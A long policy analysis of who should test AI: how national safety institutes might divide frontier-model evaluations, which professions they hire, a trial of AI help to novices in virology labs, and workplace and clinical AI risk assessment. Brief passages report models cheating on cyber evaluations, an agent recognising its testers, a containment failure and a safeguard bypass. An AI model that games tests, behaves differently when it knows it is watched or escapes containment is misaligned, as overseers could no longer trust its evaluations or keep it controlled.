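One reason to divide the work is that the institutes are short of people. If all ten members ran the same cyber tests on each new model, they would spend much of their time learning what one of them could have told the rest. Developers would also have to set up access for ten teams and answer ten sets of questions in the weeks before a launch, and would probably respond by admitting fewer teams.

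Specialisation also produces better tests. Singapore's institute knows more than most about AI safety across languages, and AISI has built simulated networks that a small institute could not afford. Only three of the member states have nuclear weapons, so the others would struggle to judge whether a model's advice on building them was accurate.

Under mutual recognition, a formal version of this idea, one authority accepts another's tests as if they were its own. The EU and the United States already do this with inspections of medicine factories, so an American inspector does not normally need to visit a plant in Ireland that Irish inspectors have passed. But the two sides first spent years assessing each other's inspectorates, and they apply detailed rules on how to make medicines. AI institutes have no comparable rules for the tests that matter most, and the Network's guidance does not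 oblige members to accept one another's results.

One reason for more than one team to test the same model is that a second team may catch a dangerous ability the first missed. Suppose, for illustration, that a competent team has a 20% chance of missing such an ability. If a second, equally skilled team works independently, the chance that both miss it is 20% of 20%, or 4%. A third team lowers it to 0.8%. The second team reduces the risk by 16 percentage points and the third by only about 3, so this argument supports two testers much more strongly than ten.

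The calculation works only if the teams make different mistakes. Two institutes that use the same questions, software and automatic grader will tend to miss the same things, and the chance of a joint failure could stay close to 20%. The Network's work on common methods makes results easier to compare and recognise, but it also makes a second test less likely to catch what the first one missed. Members could reduce this problem by agreeing on how to report and score results while each keeping some private tests, as the British and Americans did with o1.

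The testing of Fable 5 offers some support for using different testers. Researchers at Amazon found a bypass after two governments and several outside groups had spent thousands of hours on the model. This suggests that a new team with its own approach can find something new in a heavily tested model. It does not prove that the earlier testers did poor work, because they had not found a universal jailbreak and the Amazon method was not one either.

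Independence from other governments matters as well as independence of method. If Britain had agreed in 2025 to rely on American results, it would have depended on a centre that has since stopped publishing assessments of American models. British ministers would have had to rely on whatever the American government chose to tell them in private. Other members face the same risk with AISI, but to a lesser degree because it publishes more. A country that gives up testing altogether also loses the staff who could tell whether a foreign result was sound.

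It would therefore make sense for the institutes to divide testing according to what is at stake. They could accept one another's routine results on public question sets, since the guidance makes these fairly easy to check and a mistake would seldom be disastrous. Tests of languages, accents and local rules should go to the countries that know them. For the most serious hazards, such as help with biological weapons or agents that escape control, at least two institutes under different governments should test each major model with different methods. Smaller members could repeat a sample of the published results, which costs far less than a full evaluation and would give them grounds to trust the rest.

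The two institutes would also need to decide in advance what to do if they disagreed. If AISI found a danger that the US centre did not, each could suspect that the other's test was flawed, and the developer would prefer the milder result. The institutes could exchange the logs and settings from the disputed test, as far as secrecy allowed, and ask a third institute to repeat it before the launch. But only the developer can give the third institute access to an unreleased model, and the developer could refuse.

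## Which professions test the most capable models

Two institutes are more useful than one if they make different mistakes, and the same is true of the people within an institute. If an institute tests whether a new frontier model could help someone make a dangerous virus or break into a company's network, an engineer, a virologist and a statistician would each notice different faults in the test.

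### Building the test and judging the answers

Machine-learning and software engineers build and run the tests. They connect the model to the tools it may use, look for prompts and settings that bring out its full ability, and record what it does. The Australian AI Safety Institute has advertised for engineers to turn researchers' designs into "practical, scalable and reproducible experiments". Engineers also have to notice when a model gets the right result in the wrong way. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model finds the answer without carrying out the attack, its score is a poor measure of hacking ability, though the cheating may itself be worrying.

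Engineers usually cannot tell whether an answer about biology is correct, and language models can write fluently about procedures that would fail. In *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, a job advertisement that closed in September 2026, UK AISI sought a virologist who could tell scientifically meaningful answers from ones that merely sound plausible. The virologist would also help design the tests and advise on how much evidence a result needs before it informs policy.

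Security specialists do similar work on cyber tests. The US centre, then called CAISI, advertised for a senior specialist to match its test scenarios to the methods of real attackers and explain the results to officials.

### Whether a score measures the danger

Statisticians work out how far chance could explain a result. Psychometricians, who design and check tests of abilities and personality, ask whether a test measures what its designers intended, a property called construct validity. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on tests of AI agents, describes two parts of it. A test has content validity if it covers the whole ability, not only the easily measured part. It has criterion validity if its scores match an outcome outside the test, such as performance in real use. A written virology quiz with no errors could still have poor content validity as a test of whether a model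 helps people in a laboratory, because it leaves out practical skill and recovery from failed attempts.

Many AI tests have had little checking of this kind. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks with a scoring method. Only 16% of the papers describing them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and about half gave any evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure (construct validity). The 29 reviewers were specialists in machine learning and language processing, and when two of them read the same paper they agreed only moderately. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but differences in interpretation can't explain such a widespread lack of statistics.

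Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, used a method from the social sciences to compare the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If two benchmarks both measure bias, they should rank the models in roughly the same order, and that order should differ from the one on a reasoning test. Rankings on safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. On one common bias test, the ranking by accuracy was closer to the rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. A developer could therefore report an improvement in fairness when its model had mainly become better at reasoning.

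Weak agreement between two benchmarks does not prove that either is bad, because they may measure different but legitimate kinds of safety. The study also covered only short tests that a computer can score. Institutes' private questions about weapons are harder to check this way because outsiders cannot run them.

### A trial with 153 novices

Researchers have to study people to find out whether a model helps them do something dangerous. Social scientists and medical researchers have long experience of this, and the largest published laboratory trial of the question used their methods. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial in Massachusetts from June to August 2025, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it.

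The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The organisers gave them goals and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

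The main question was how many participants would complete the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 62.5% (40 of 64) |

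Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant, and it is less reliable than it looks because leaving out the people who dropped out weakens the protection against bias that random assignment gives. The researchers later combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

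The trial was too small given how few participants succeeded. Its planners had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it is weak evidence that AI made no difference. It also tested the tasks separately, supplied the equipment and materials, and used models that are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

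Developers sometimes draw firmer conclusions from much weaker trials. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a very small study of whether the company's model gave novices more help than the Chinese model Kimi K3 in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection acknowledged the small sample, an outlier and the lack of statistical significance, but still concluded that neither model gave novices material help. A statistician would have allowed it to say only that the study was inconclusive. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that people often rely on such trials without knowing where the assumptions stop applying.

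Biologists have since reinterpreted the Active Site trial. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right materials for the DNA task. Only 12 succeeded, or 21%, which suggested that a lack of practical skill was the main obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans checked the laboratory notebooks for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026) and found that many participants had asked for right and wrong materials together and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked, which raises the success rate to 41%. The models had often given wrong advice, and models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. The need for practical skill may therefore protect the public less than the trial first suggested.

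Trials on a computer have had different results from laboratory trials. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against comparing such figures directly with laboratory results, because the tasks are very different. Both sets of results can be right if AI helps much more with planning than with laboratory work.

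Good trials are slow and expensive. According to METR (2026), the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people over a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. In the same post, one of the trial's senior authors proposes that researchers run about two such trials a year and use them to check the faster tests. This would suit closed models, because developers can tighten their safeguards after a late result, but not open-weight models.

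*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study, rejects seeking statistical power and recommends describing in detail how AI changes people's behaviour. The notebooks from the Active Site trial support this recommendation, since they showed what the success rates had not. But a minister also needs to know whether more people succeed with AI than without it, which only a large enough comparison can show.

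### From results to a safety argument

Safety engineers connect the evidence to a conclusion, often in a safety case. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. A safety engineer would split this into smaller claims: that the tests covered each step at which a novice would need help, that the testers brought out the model's full ability, and that added tools would not make the model much more useful. They would then look for evidence against each claim. The Active Site trial would support part of the first claim for models from mid-2025, but it would not be evidence about experts. In 2024, AISI published a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities.

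The argument also has to show how the hazard translates into risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold effect. This is only a judgement, but it makes explicit a step that test reports often leave to the reader.

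Safety engineers have less prior work to draw on when the hazard is an AI agent that acts outside its instructions. In an advertisement from early 2026, UK AISI announced a new team to work on risk models for agents, which it described as far less developed than those for cyber security or for chemistry and biology.

### The case for the older safety professions

Critics from several older fields think AI safety relies too much on computer science. Human factors (ergonomics) is the profession that studies how people, tools and organisations work together and designs for safe performance. Its specialists argue that the hazard often lies in the whole system, including the operators, their managers and the rules they work under, and that controls must be designed in from the start.

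*AI Safety: Navigating the Expanding Landscape of Potential Harms* (2024), by Habli and McDermid, safety engineers at the University of York, gives an example. In 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. The software had misclassified her, but investigators named the human operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Uber's safety culture had made operators more likely to trust the car too much. A test of the software alone would have found only the misclassification.

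The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, held a NIST-funded workshop in June and July 2024 and published a record of it, *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025). Tara Behrend of Michigan State University named management, applied psychology, sociology and occupational health as key fields. Missy Cummings of George Mason University warned against assuming that a system built for one setting will work in another, and cited self-driving cars that moved to San Francisco without enough training on the city's articulated buses. Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, described a call centre that automated its easy calls, which left staff with only hard ones and increased their stress.

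David Bates of Harvard University warned that people may supervise AI less closely as it becomes more accurate, a problem that matters especially for model testing. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 10% to 4%, while the share of errors its users catch falls from 80% to 25%. Uncaught errors then rise from 2% to 3% of the model's outputs, although the model has improved on every test.

The workshop is better evidence of these specialists' concerns than of what their methods would achieve. The National Academies note that the proceedings contain the participants' own opinions, which the other participants and the planning committee did not endorse.

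Defenders of the present mix can reply that AI models behave in new ways and that the older methods assume a defined use. An engineer analysing a train's brakes knows what they are for, but nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model. A model can also respond to the test itself. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in a closed test environment had identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators. Testing such a system requires detailed knowledge of how models work. Some human factors specialists still doubted in 2023 that general machine intelligence was possible, and an assessment based on that view would have missed much of what models can now do.

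Habli and McDermid accept part of this reply. They think current safety methods might not work if applied to every moral, political and economic harm from AI. They would keep the focus on physical, psychological and environmental harm, and treat other problems, such as misinformation, as possible causes of such harm. They leave open whether safety engineering should expand or a new profession should take over.

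The reply is convincing for the first stage of an assessment, when testers find out what a model can do, but less so once they turn to risk, which depends on the people and organisations around the model. The institutes' own laboratories also have a defined use and known operators. AISI's containment failure in July 2026 involved the kind of hazard that a conventional analysis of a laboratory should look for.

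### Whom two institutes hire

Advertisements and careers pages from AISI and the US centre partly support the critics.

| Profession | AISI | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning and software engineers | Yes | Yes |
| Biologists | Virologists and bacteriologists | Biological security experts |
| Cyber security specialists | Yes | Yes |
| Measurement specialists | Not named as a profession | Measurement scientists |
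| Social and behavioural scientists | Yes | Not named as a profession |
| Safety engineers | Not named | Not named |
| Human factors specialists | Not named | Not named |

AISI's teams include more professions than the criticism suggests. Its chemical and biological team includes behavioural scientists and weapons policy specialists. The team that studies AI's effects on society welcomed specialists in economics, cognitive science and criminology in a June 2026 job advertisement (UK AISI, *Research Engineer*), though every applicant had to be able to program. AISI also uses methods from professions that are not in the table. It has published work on safety cases, as well as software for the statistical analysis of tests.

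The US centre, CAISSI, is closer to the critics' description, but it has a team for one of the problems they raise. According to its careers page, the Applied Systems team tests AI in real workplaces and checks whether benchmarks are valid. None of CAISSI's teams was hiring when it updated the page on 30 September 2026.

The two institutes also set different conditions for biologists. AISI did not require its virologist to be a machine-learning researcher. For a post testing specialised biological models, CAISI required experience related to information technology and research on biological AI, and did not accept education as a qualification, so an experienced virologist who had never worked with such models could not have qualified. Some of this is reasonable because the job involves adapting the models. But CAISI also classed a general research scientist's post as "IT Specialist" in December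 2025 (CAISI, 2025), so federal job categories may be narrowing the range of applicants.

### Testers who come from the developers

Few people outside the leading companies have trained a frontier model, so the institutes recruit from the firms whose products they test. AISI's early recruits included leaders from DeepMind, and a later UK AISI advertisement mentions former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. The advertisement for a virologist listed experience at a frontier developer as an advantage. People who have worked at these companies know which questions to ask and which weaknesses a company's own tests tend to miss. But they may share their former colleagues' assumptions, own stock in a developer or hope to work for one again.

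Disclosure deals with only some of these conflicts. The US centre's biology evaluator must file a financial report within 30 days of starting and every year after that. That report is confidential, whereas members of the EU's scientific panel must publish their interests. Neither disclosure would show whether a tester hopes to work for a developer later. A waiting period before testers could join a developer would address this more directly, but it would deter the specialists whom institutes borrow for a year or two. A less restrictive rule would bar testers from assessing the models of a former employer or of any company in which they own shares.

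Hiring from more professions would also help. A virologist from a public health laboratory or a safety engineer from the railways can return to a career that does not depend on AI companies. This protection is incomplete, because AI companies also hire biologists and security specialists.

The Active Site trial shows how procedure can limit the influence of people with an interest in the result. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, which commented on the design and authorised publication. But the researchers had registered the main outcome before the trial began and the analysis plan before they learned who was in which group, so nobody could choose a more convenient measure after seeing the results. An institute cannot publish a plan that contains secret test questions, but it could give a sealed copy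 to another institute, which could later check whether the testers had followed it.

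## Which professions assess AI used at work

AI used at work usually has a defined use, unlike a frontier model. An assessor can, for example, visit a warehouse, watch the drivers and count how often the system makes a mistake. In Great Britain, employers must make sure that somebody does this, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, enforces the duty.

### How British industry uses AI

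To learn what there was to regulate, HSE's own scientists catalogued 247 uses of AI in 14 sectors (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*). HSE staff entered the cases they knew of into a database. From August to November 2024, the team also ran an anonymous survey, mostly through LinkedIn, which asked people in industry what they used AI for, what could go wrong and how they made sure the system was reliable. The two sources produced 294 entries, and the researchers removed 47, including duplicates, complaints about AI and wish lists.

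The team drew up a classification scheme with 13 main categories, such as the sector, the type of AI and whether it worked in real time. It first tried to sort the free-text descriptions by purpose using software that formed groups automatically, but there were too few cases for this to work. It then defined the groups itself and used a language model to match each description to the nearest one. Descriptions not close enough to any group went into "Other". In a check of 100 entries, the software was right on 84.

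| Purpose | Share of cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Health and safety management | 25.9% | Drafting risk assessments, analysing accident reports |
| Control of plant and equipment | 21.0% | Driverless forklifts, quarry vehicles |
| Monitoring of people and sites | 16.2% | Cameras that check for protective equipment, fatigue detectors |
| Maintenance | 3.6% | Spotting early signs of equipment failure |
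| Other | 33.2% | Descriptions that fitted no group, sometimes because they covered several uses |

In a second, finer sorting, the most common single use was writing health and safety documents (25.1% of cases), which is part of the safety practitioner's own job. One company used GPT-4 for this and reported accuracy above 90%. If that meant nine statements in ten were correct, a risk assessment with 30 statements would contain three errors. The company relied on managers to find errors and did not use the model for high-risk work.

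Many of the risks that respondents named concern workers, who may trust an AI system too much, lose skills they no longer practise, feel stressed by constant monitoring, or ignore warnings that come too often. Respondents also mentioned wrong safety assessments, collisions with autonomous machines, cyber attacks, and cameras that fail to detect hazards for some groups of people because of flaws in the training data.

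Respondents varied widely in how well they understood AI and its assurance. Of those who reported using computer vision, 23.5% did not know what type of AI it was. Chambers and colleagues suggest that many users buy a complete camera system without realising what it contains. Buyers who do not know that a camera system was trained on examples will not ask whether those examples included people kneeling or working in the dark. Some respondents had an independent party check their system, but that party could be another part of the same company.

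The respondents chose to take part, so the study does not show how common these uses are in Britain, and AI has changed a great deal since 2024. The study is more useful as a catalogue of hazards. HSE staff keep adding to the database, and inspectors can search it to see whether anyone has reported a similar system.

### What an employer has to do

Most of the law that HSE enforces comes from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which sets goals and leaves the methods to the employer. HSE therefore considers that this law applies whatever the technology. An employer whose use of AI affects health and safety must assess the risk, including the risk of cyber attack, and reduce it "so far as is reasonably practicable", which in practice means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk. Manchester City Council's *Managing health and safety* explains to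 local firms that the assessment must be "suitable and sufficient" and cover members of the public as well as employees.

Regulation 7 of *The Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999* requires most employers to appoint one or more competent persons to help them. It defines competence as enough "training and experience or knowledge and other qualities" to assist properly, but does not name a profession or qualification. An employer that appoints several people must ensure they cooperate and have enough time and resources. Employers must also prefer a competent employee to an outside consultant.

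HSE's *A competent person* (2021) adds that the level of competence needed depends on how complex the situation is. An office manager could probably assess a chatbot that drafts a cleaning rota. A chemical plant where AI sets the fill level of tanks would need a process safety engineer and someone who understands the model. The rule is flexible, but it relies on employers to recognise when their usual adviser lacks the necessary expertise, which is difficult for a firm that does not know its cameras use machine learning.

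As a market surveillance authority, HSE also polices the design and supply of workplace machinery, including machinery that contains AI. It can therefore pursue both the warehouse that uses a faulty warning system and the firm that sold the system. Its inspectors can prohibit an activity that risks serious injury. AISI has supported HSE research on AI in process safety, combining its knowledge of AI models with HSE's knowledge of industrial plants.

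The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) wants employers to manage AI like any other risk. In 2026/27 it plans to publish new guidance on how the law applies to AI and consult on changes to the rules for reporting injuries and dangerous occurrences. British employers already have a duty to assess a risky AI system, whereas the EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems. But until HSE publishes the guidance, a careful employer has little basis for judging how much testing is enough.

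### Proposals from the United States

The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) does research and gives advice but, like most AI safety institutes, cannot enforce anything. It is part of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A 2024 commentary summarised by CDC offers five ways to establish that an AI system is safe for a workplace:

- Safety practitioners learn enough computer science to manage AI systems themselves.
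- Developers and safety practitioners evaluate the system together.
- An independent auditor examines it before deployment.
- A certification body confirms that the developer followed accepted principles.
- The safety practitioner builds up detailed evidence, for instance in a safety case.

The commentary acknowledges drawbacks. It calls the first option technically burdensome. Auditors would have to use general risk assessment standards until there are good ones for AI, and a developer may refuse to give access to parts of the system that it regards as trade secrets. Certification depends on customers or governments demanding it. Design faults may also stay hidden until people start using the system, so audits and certificates cannot replace workplace checks.

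Joint evaluation looks the most practical of the five, because the developer knows how the system works and the practitioner knows where it will operate. An independent audit is worth adding when a failure could kill someone, since the developer and the practitioner may both want the project to succeed. Whichever method the employer chooses, the commentary recommends paying as much attention to the workers as to the technology. It draws on "joint optimisation", the principle that designers should improve a machine and the work around it together.

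### A camera that warns forklift drivers

Suppose a warehouse owner wants to fit each of ten forklifts with a camera that sounds a warning when a pedestrian comes too close. HSE's cases include systems that give such warnings. The figures in this example are invented.

The **safety practitioner** first asks why people walk near the trucks at all. Under the 1999 regulations, avoiding a risk comes before warning people about it, so a barrier or a separate door may be a better purchase than a camera. The **worker representative** knows where people actually walk. At the end of a shift, for example, workers may cut through the loading bay because the clocking-off terminal is on the far side. Testing the camera would not reveal this hazard, and moving the terminal would cost little.

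If some people still have to work near the trucks, the assessors list what could go wrong with the camera:

- It misses a person who is kneeling, half hidden or badly lit.
- It warns too late for the driver to stop.
- It stops working and nobody notices.
- It warns so often about nothing that drivers ignore it.
- Drivers look around less, or pedestrians walk closer, because they trust it.
- A driver brakes hard at a false warning and drops the load.
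- Managers use the footage to discipline drivers, who become stressed or cover the lens.

The **machinery engineer** deals with the second and third. A truck moving at 10 km/h covers 2.8 metres a second, so if the video takes half a second to process, the truck travels 1.4 metres before the driver hears anything. The engineer adds the braking distance with a full load and sets the warning zone accordingly. The engineer also ensures that a dirty lens or a lost connection triggers a fault signal, because the driver could otherwise take silence to mean that the way is clear. Respondents to HSE's survey reported such problems with site cameras, including blind spots and unreliable connections.

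The **data scientist** checks whether the supplier's test images resemble this warehouse and measures how often the camera misses people, separately for night shifts, different clothing and different postures. The number of trials also matters, because a camera that detects a person in all 60 trials could still have a true miss rate as high as about 5%.

The next step is a trial with real drivers. Suppose pedestrians enter a danger zone 200 times in an eight-hour shift, and drivers without a camera fail to notice 20 of these entries. The supplier offers two settings.

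| Per shift, all ten trucks | No camera | More sensitive | Less sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians in a danger zone | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Correct warnings | – | 190 | 180 |
| Missed pedestrians | – | 10 | 20 |
| False warnings | – | 610 | 110 |
| Pedestrians the drivers do not notice unaided | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Of these, noticed thanks to a warning | – | 19 | 24 |
| Pedestrians the drivers never notice | 20 | 21 | 6 |

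The more sensitive camera detects 95% of pedestrians and the other 90%, so a buyer who compared only detection rates would choose the first. But it gives 800 warnings a shift, one every six minutes for each driver, and three in four are false. In this example, the drivers come to rely on the camera and look around less, yet respond to only half of its warnings, so they overlook about as many people as before. With the less sensitive camera, each driver hears 29 warnings a shift, most of them genuine, and responds to nine in ten.

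The data scientist can supply the figures for warnings and misses. The **ergonomist**, or human factors specialist, finds the figures in the last three rows by watching drivers at work, and may also discover that the warning sounds like the truck's reversing alarm or does not indicate which way to look. Neither could have chosen the right setting alone. They would also need to compare where the camera and the drivers miss people, because the table's figures are right only if the camera detects the people drivers overlook as reliably as it detects others. If the camera and the drivers tend to miss people in the same dark corner, the camera helps less.

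The **occupational psychologist** asks why drivers ignore warnings. If drivers have a target for pallets moved per hour, they fall behind each time they stop, and a better warning sound will not change that. Fear of the camera footage could also make them stop reporting near misses. In one of HSE's cases, a company limited this problem by having supervisors review what the cameras flagged and ruling out automated discipline.

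An **occupational physician** would think of the driver who can no longer hear the high-pitched alarm after years of noisy work. The physician can tell the manager that this driver needs a light or a vibrating seat without disclosing the diagnosis. Headaches or poor sleep among several drivers might be the first sign that the warnings are wearing them out.

The safety practitioner combines these findings in the risk assessment and compares the camera with the alternatives. If a barrier cut encounters from 200 to 50 a shift, drivers without cameras would overlook about 5 people, slightly fewer than with the better camera setting alone, though the warehouse's managers might still want both measures.

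The assessment also needs repeating after a software update, because an update can change the miss rate. Safe Work Australia warned in 2026 that introducing or changing an AI system can create or alter risks, according to Food Processing's *WHS guidelines released on risks of AI in the workplace*.

Few warehouses employ seven such specialists, and they don't need to. The supplier can provide the engineering and data tests if the customer knows to ask for them, and an occupational health service can review the alarm in an hour or two. A short trial would reveal most problems involving the drivers. A small firm will find the ergonomist and the psychologist hardest to replace, because a supplier cannot measure in a laboratory how warnings affect the firm's own drivers.

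### What worker representatives can do

Unlike the other six, worker representatives have a legal right to be consulted. Under the *Safety Representatives and Safety Committees Regulations 1977*, as amended, an employer must consult union safety representatives "in good time" about the health and safety consequences of planning and introducing new technology. So the warehouse owner should talk to them before signing a contract for the cameras.

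Union representatives may also investigate hazards and complaints, inspect the workplace every three months, and inspect it again after a substantial change such as new machinery. They can see documents that safety law requires the employer to keep, and they get paid time off for training. To qualify, they must, where practicable, have worked for the employer for two years or have two years' experience of similar work.

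Consultation does not give representatives a veto, and an employer may withhold information if disclosing it would seriously damage its own business or a supplier's, unless the damage would come from what the information reveals about health and safety. A supplier could try to use this exception to protect details of its model, but would struggle to argue that it covers the number of pedestrians the camera missed.

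Consultation arrangements are weaker in workplaces without union representatives. The Health and Safety (Consultation with Employees) Regulations 1996 impose the same duty to consult employees about new technology, but the employer may consult them directly or through representatives they elect. Elected representatives can raise hazards with the employer and speak to inspectors, but the regulations do not give them the union representatives' right to carry out inspections.

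Representatives may disagree with the regulator about monitoring. At HSE's annual meeting in July 2025, Rob McGill, national health and safety officer of the union Unite, objected that employers were using AI excessively to watch workers. HSE's chief executive, Sarah Albon, replied that monitoring was not "Big Brother" unless employers extended it beyond safety, according to British Safety Council's *HSE defends use of AI for protecting workers at AGM*. The distinction is sensible, but a driver filmed at work cannot see what happens to the footage. A written agreement on who may view it and for what purpose would give representatives terms to check the employer against.

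### Who should lead

In *The digital dilemma* (2026), the Institution of Occupational Safety and Health (IOSH), a professional body with 50,000 members, calls on safety practitioners to take part in the planning, design and rollout of AI, and to work with technology and data specialists, personnel managers and lawyers. For AI tools that manage safety, the American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP) goes further and says safety professionals should oversee both the tools and the removal of hazards the tools identify. Its board approved this position, *The Role of AI in the Future of Work and Safety*, in September 2024.

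Both bodies stand to benefit from a larger role for their members, and technical staff have reason to be skeptical. ASSP acknowledges that many safety professionals say they lack knowledge about AI. An engineer might reasonably object to a project leader who cannot tell whether a 95% detection rate is good or whether the test behind it was fair. Safety practitioners also use AI to write risk assessments, so they might ask a language model to judge the risks of another AI system and not notice what the model left out.

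But technical staff can miss things too. In the forklift example, a team of engineers and data scientists could have delivered a camera that had an excellent detection rate but made nobody safer. They would have had no particular reason to suggest moving the clocking-off terminal. The person in charge needs to be able to decide against using the AI system, which is harder for someone whose job is to install it.

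For most systems the safety practitioner is therefore the better choice to lead, provided that a technical specialist decides whether the performance figures are sound. Where AI controls a hazardous process, a process safety engineer should lead, because a mistake could cause an explosion and the safeguards are largely engineering measures. The 1999 regulations allow either arrangement. The English health service is stricter and requires a registered clinician to be responsible for the safety assessment of a health IT system.

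Many organisations have no one in charge of the AI they use at work. ASSP surveyed nearly 1,000 safety professionals in July 2026, and 86% said their organisations were trying out or expanding AI in safety work. Occupational Health & Safety's *ASSP Survey Finds AI Adoption Growing in Workplace Safety* (2026) lists the obstacles they named, including the lack of a clear owner or priority (59%), data quality (62%) and mistrust of the tools (55%).

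According to Human Resources Director's *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (2026), workers blame leaders and safety teams, rather than employees, when an AI-written safety document that nobody reviewed leads to an injury. Safety practitioners may therefore get the blame for an AI system even if someone else chose it, so they have good reason to ask for a say in the choice.

### Training and competence

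Evidence on training comes mostly from surveys by organisations with something to promote. IOSH's white paper draws on an online survey of 1,059 senior decision-makers in 22 countries. When their businesses introduced physical technology such as drones or wearable devices, 41% gave workers safety training and 40% consulted them about safety. Yet 88% said that workers were informed, consulted and included when new technology came in. Perhaps businesses talk to staff more often about how to use a device than about how it might hurt them.

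Boocock (2026), in *IOSH demands action as tech outpaces worker protection*, inverts the first figure, stating that 59% of organisations introduce these tools "without any safety training at all". The survey supports this only as a rough guide. It asked managers, not workers, more than half of the respondents came from remote or hybrid organisations, and only 13% were in manufacturing. IOSH also accepts that the answers do not show whether the training prevented harm.

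Safety professionals in the United States sound more confident. *Workplace safety leaders are adopting AI, but warn guardrails are needed* (2026), from the software company Wolters Kluwer, reports that more than 80% of those the company surveyed with the National Safety Council in early 2026 said their organisations were ready to adopt AI. Yet 90% had at least one concern, and over-reliance was a prominent one. Being ready to buy a system is also different from being ready to assess it. The National Safety Council found that 87% thought mental health was part of their job, but that their immediate priorities were operational risks such as fatigue and infectious disease. They could therefore easily overlook stress from constant monitoring.

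IOSH wants its members' continuing training to cover the risks of new technology, digital literacy and data analysis. This is more realistic than turning them into computer scientists. To assess the forklift camera, a practitioner would need to know the difference between a missed warning and a false one, why 60 trials are too few, and what to ask about the training images. A course of a few days could teach that, and the practitioner would then also know when to call in a data scientist.

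Researchers are also studying whether AI weakens assessors' existing skills. HSE's ThinkSHARP project examines "cognitive offloading", the habit of leaving one's thinking to a machine, in hazardous industries and critical infrastructure. In March, HSE invited engineers and safety professionals to describe how they use AI in safety decisions (*Health and safety updates*, 2026). A European project, PEROSH's *Exploring the Role of AI-based Chatbots in Occupational Health and Safety* (2026), examines how chatbots affect safety professionals' practice and competence. If these studies find that practitioners who rely on AI become worse at spotting hazards unaided, training courses will need to include regular practice without it.

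## Which professions assess AI used in patient care

The English health service makes a clinician, called the clinical safety officer, responsible for assessing a health IT system. Two clinical safety standards require this role, and they apply to AI as they do to other software.

### England's clinical safety officer

The DCB0129 standard applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals, GP practices and care providers that use their products. Each manufacturer and each user needs a clinical safety officer, usually a doctor, nurse or pharmacist, who must be on a professional register and understand risk management. Each organisation also writes a safety case and keeps a hazard log, a running list of what could go wrong and what it has done about it.

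Suppose a company sells GP practices a tool that listens to consultations and drafts the notes. The work would go roughly like this:

1. The company's officer writes a plan that sets out what the tool is for, who will use it and how much risk is acceptable.
2. Clinicians and engineers look for hazards. For example, a patient mentions an allergy to penicillin and the draft leaves it out.
3. They score each hazard by severity and likelihood. A missed allergy could kill someone, so even a fairly unlikely omission needs attention.
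4. They add controls and score the hazard again. The tool could compare each draft with the allergies already in the patient's record.
5. The officer approves the safety case, and the company gives it to the practice.
6. The practice's own officer repeats the exercise for local conditions, such as noisy rooms and patients who speak through an interpreter.
7. The practice's managers decide whether to start using the tool. Both organisations update their logs after incidents and new versions.

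The sixth step is the most useful for AI. The company may count on doctors reading every draft before signing it, but the practice knows that its doctors are running 20 minutes late by eleven o'clock and may not have time to.

The third step is the weakest. A clinician can judge what a missed allergy would do to a patient but has no special training in measuring how often a language model misses one. The likelihood score is a guess unless a data scientist or statistician has tested the tool on realistic consultations.

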